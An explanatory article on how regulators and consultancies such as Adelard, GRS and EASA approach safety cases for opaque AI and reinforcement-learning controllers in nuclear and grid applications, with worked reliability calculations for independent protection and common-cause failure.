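The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) commissioned *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) from the safety consultancy Adelard. The analysis starts from the fact that engineers cannot fully specify how an AI system should behave. If they could state the right output for every input, they could probably write a conventional program. Supervised learning uses training data in place of a specification, while RL uses the reward and the simulator. Anything missing from the reward and simulator, such as N-1 security in Jendrian and colleagues' study, is therefore missing from the specification too.

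A trained model's decision process is also opaque. Engineers can usually locate and correct a fault in conventional software, but to correct a trained model they have to change the data or the algorithm and train it again. Retraining can change the output for any input and may introduce errors where the model was previously correct, so engineers have to repeat all the tests after each correction.

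The model's opacity makes hazard analysis difficult. Analysts normally trace how one component's failure causes the whole system to fail, but they cannot trace how a flaw in the training data will affect a particular output. Adelard considers it more practical to treat the model's failures as random, even though the same input may always produce the same error.

Testing cannot establish that a neural network will work across its whole input range. If a conventional controller works at 40 and 50 degrees, an engineer may reasonably expect it to work at 45. A neural network can work at 40 and 50 but fail at 45, and there are far too many possible inputs to test them all. Adelard concludes that AI components cannot currently reach the reliability of conventional software, except perhaps in the simplest applications.

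Operators may have to diagnose faults in the AI as well as in the plant. Adelard warns that a person or an automatic monitor may intervene in a sound plan because its first steps look so unusual. TenneT's simulated multi-step grid plans could provoke this reaction. Operators need to be able to query the system about its reasoning and data to judge such a plan, and Adelard wants interfaces that allow this.

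Besides being able to question the system, the operator has to notice in time that something is wrong and know how to reach a safe state. Adelard also criticises adding a person to a system as a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for problems they could not reasonably have detected. Fear of being held accountable in this way may lead operators to refuse advice, and an explanation cannot remove that fear if they have too little time to act.

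### Two opposite errors in trusting a machine

In September 2024, ONR and its Canadian and US counterparts jointly published principles for developing AI in nuclear applications. In a passage that Adelard quotes, the three regulators warn that people may second-guess everything an AI system does, or may trust it so completely that they stop checking it, which makes them ineffective as a backup.

The regulators suggest guardrails such as conventional software, more training and better procedures. They also say that a system may need to indicate its uncertainty and raise an alarm when its performance is questionable. These signals, like the alarms in the 2021 grid competition, help people decide when to doubt a system but do not explain its individual decisions.

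Germany has no operating nuclear power stations, but its authorities still license plants under decommissioning and facilities for nuclear fuel and waste. *Einsatz und Qualifizierung von Methoden der künstlichen Intelligenz in kerntechnischen Anlagen* (Gebhardt, Mbonjo and Shvab, 2024) reviews ways to qualify AI for nuclear use, which means demonstrating that it is fit for a task that affects safety. GRS, Germany's research organisation for nuclear safety, produced the report for the environment ministry.

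Gebhardt and colleagues examine three obstacles to using AI in nuclear applications. Nuclear rules call for deterministic behaviour while many AI methods involve chance, people cannot follow how an algorithm reaches its result, and verification may be difficult. They also ask whether existing requirements for control software can apply to AI, and how important to safety an AI application could conceivably be.

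The first obstacle is the easiest to remove for RL. Engineers can stop training and make the policy always take its highest-scoring action, so that the same input always produces the same output. This makes the controller deterministic but no easier to understand, and a slightly different input may still lead to a very different action.

Gebhardt and colleagues also want to know whether an AI application offers a safety gain over conventional methods. That question matters in Britain too, where a nuclear site must show that its risks are as low as reasonably practicable. Adelard argues that an AI system with imperfect reliability can meet this test if it reduces other risks by more than it adds and the remaining risk is tolerable. A robot that sometimes gets stuck may be justified if it keeps people out of a highly radioactive room.

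### How to argue that an opaque controller is safe

British nuclear practice justifies computer-based systems in two parts. The developers show that they followed good practice from specification to commissioning, and independent assessors test and analyse the result. Adelard expects both parts to apply to AI but finds both weaker, because good practice for training models is still changing and assessors can often do little more than test a trained model as a black box. The safety case therefore has to rely more on the system around the model.

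Consider an invented RL controller at a nuclear site that regulates the cooling of a tank of radioactive liquid. The argument for its safety could proceed in four steps:

1. **State the function.** The controller keeps the liquid between 30 and 40 °C with as little energy as possible. Nobody relies on it to prevent boiling.
2. **Assume that the learned part may fail.** The analysts suppose that the controller could close the cooling valve completely at the worst possible time. They do not need to know why it would do so.
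3. **Limit the consequence with independent protection.** A separate thermometer and a simple switch open a backup cooling line at 60 °C, early enough to prevent boiling whatever the controller does.
4. **Decide how much reliance and explanation is needed.** If the switch is good enough, operators do not need a reason for each valve movement. If safety depends on an operator noticing the rise in temperature, that person needs a clear warning and enough time to act.

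EASA (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI tools that aviation organisations use. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need formal qualification. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk. EASA adds that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough on its own.

### A calculation with independent protection

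Engineers call each occasion on which protection has to act a demand. Suppose the tank's controller causes one dangerous demand a year, and the switch fails once in 1,000 demands. If the two failures are independent, the expected number of accidents is:

1 demand per year × 1/1,000 = 0.001 accidents per year

This is one accident in 1,000 years on average. Over a 40-year working life, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − e^(−0.04), or about 4 percent. Whether that is tolerable depends on how serious the accident would be. If it could harm people outside the site, the designers would probably need another layer of protection.

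Assuming that the controller fails reduces the testing needed to demonstrate safety. To show with 95 percent confidence that the controller alone causes danger less than once in 1,000 years, the company would need about 3,000 years of operation without a dangerous failure. To show with the same confidence that the switch fails less than once in 1,000 demands, the company would need about 3,000 successful tests, which would take 250 hours at five minutes each. The tests also remain valid when engineers retrain the controller, as long as the new version does not place more frequent or different demands on the switch.

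Multiplying the two figures is only correct if the failures have separate causes. Suppose that the controller and the switch share a thermometer. If it sticks at 35 °C, the controller may reduce the cooling too far, and the switch will not react because it receives the same reading. For the share s of dangerous demands that have such a common cause, protection always fails:

accidents per year = s × 1 + (1 − s) × 1/1,000

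| Dangerous demands with a common cause | Accidents per year | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.002 | 500 years |
| 1 in 50 | 0.021 | 48 years |
| 1 in 10 | 0.101 | 10 years |

If one dangerous demand in 50 has a common cause, accidents are about 21 times as frequent as the simple calculation suggests. A better switch that fails once in 10,000 demands would lengthen the average interval between accidents only from 48 years to 50, whereas a second thermometer could remove the main cause.

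With RL, the simulator can also be a common cause of failure. If it underestimates how quickly the liquid heats up, the controller learns to use too little cooling, and engineers who use the same simulator to set the switch choose a temperature at which the backup line opens too late. Both parts then pass every test in the simulator. Engineers should therefore check the protection against a separate calculation or measurements from the real tank.

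The same fault may also mislead both the controller and the operator. If the tank's thermometer sticks at 35 °C, a normal temperature, a faithful explanation of the controller's action would cite that false reading and could persuade the operator that nothing needs attention. An independent temperature reading would help the operator more than a better explanation.

Explanations can still help engineers find common causes of failure. If an analysis shows that the policy depends almost entirely on one thermometer, engineers know that the protection system must use a different one. They can check this on the finished controller by changing the thermometer reading and watching the valve.

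On a power grid, an N-1 calculation before each switching action would have to replace the simple switch. That calculation may use the same measurements and network model as the controller. If the model has a circuit breaker in the wrong position, the controller may propose an unsafe action and the check may approve it.

### Whether approval should depend on explanation

Regulators and their advisers differ on how essential explanation is for approval. EASA calls explainability "a key property that any safety-related AI-based system should possess". Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists transparency among the challenges that EASA's proposed rules address. POST, which advises the UK Parliament, wants people to be able to trace the chain of decisions in the electricity system.

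The best argument for this position is that tests cover only the situations somebody thought of. A controller can pass every test for the wrong reason, as a network might if it recognised helicopters by a triangular shape. An explanation can expose the wrong reason before the controller meets a situation where it leads to an error. Pilots have another reason to want explanations, since they may have to take over from a system at short notice and bear the consequences.

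Adelard treats explainability as one of several characteristics that make a system trustworthy, alongside others such as accuracy and reliability, and assesses the safety of the system as a whole. Ofgem accepts black-box systems under certain conditions. The best argument for not relying on explanations is that they do not measure how often a controller fails. An explanation may also misrepresent how the controller reached its decision, so accepting it as proof of safety would be less safe than assuming the controller will fail in the worst way and requiring working protection.

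Formal verification, or proving mathematically that a system has a certain property, could also replace some explanation. It works best on simple parts. Engineers may be able to prove that a switch opens the backup line whenever its thermometer reads 60 °C, though the proof assumes that the thermometer is accurate. For a neural network, Adelard mentions proofs that the program will not crash, but these do not show that its decisions are sensible.

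EASA's framework contains elements of both positions. One part covers reducing the remaining risk when applicants cannot fully open the black box. EASA also wrote in its 2026 conference paper that the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context. A strict explainability condition would be hard to apply anyway, because no regulator has defined how complete an explanation must be.

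The case for requiring explanations is strongest for engineers and investigators, who have time to test whether an explanation is faithful and can use it to find faults that protection would miss. For operators, the case depends on the task. Someone who must approve a 15-step switching plan needs to understand the plan and its consequences, while someone who supervises a well-protected cooling valve mainly needs to know when to stop the controller. If independent protection cannot limit the harm, as may be true of some grid switching errors, a good explanation of the policy does not make up for that. The regulator would then have reason to keep the controller in advisory mode and to require that operators have the time and means to check its advice themselves.
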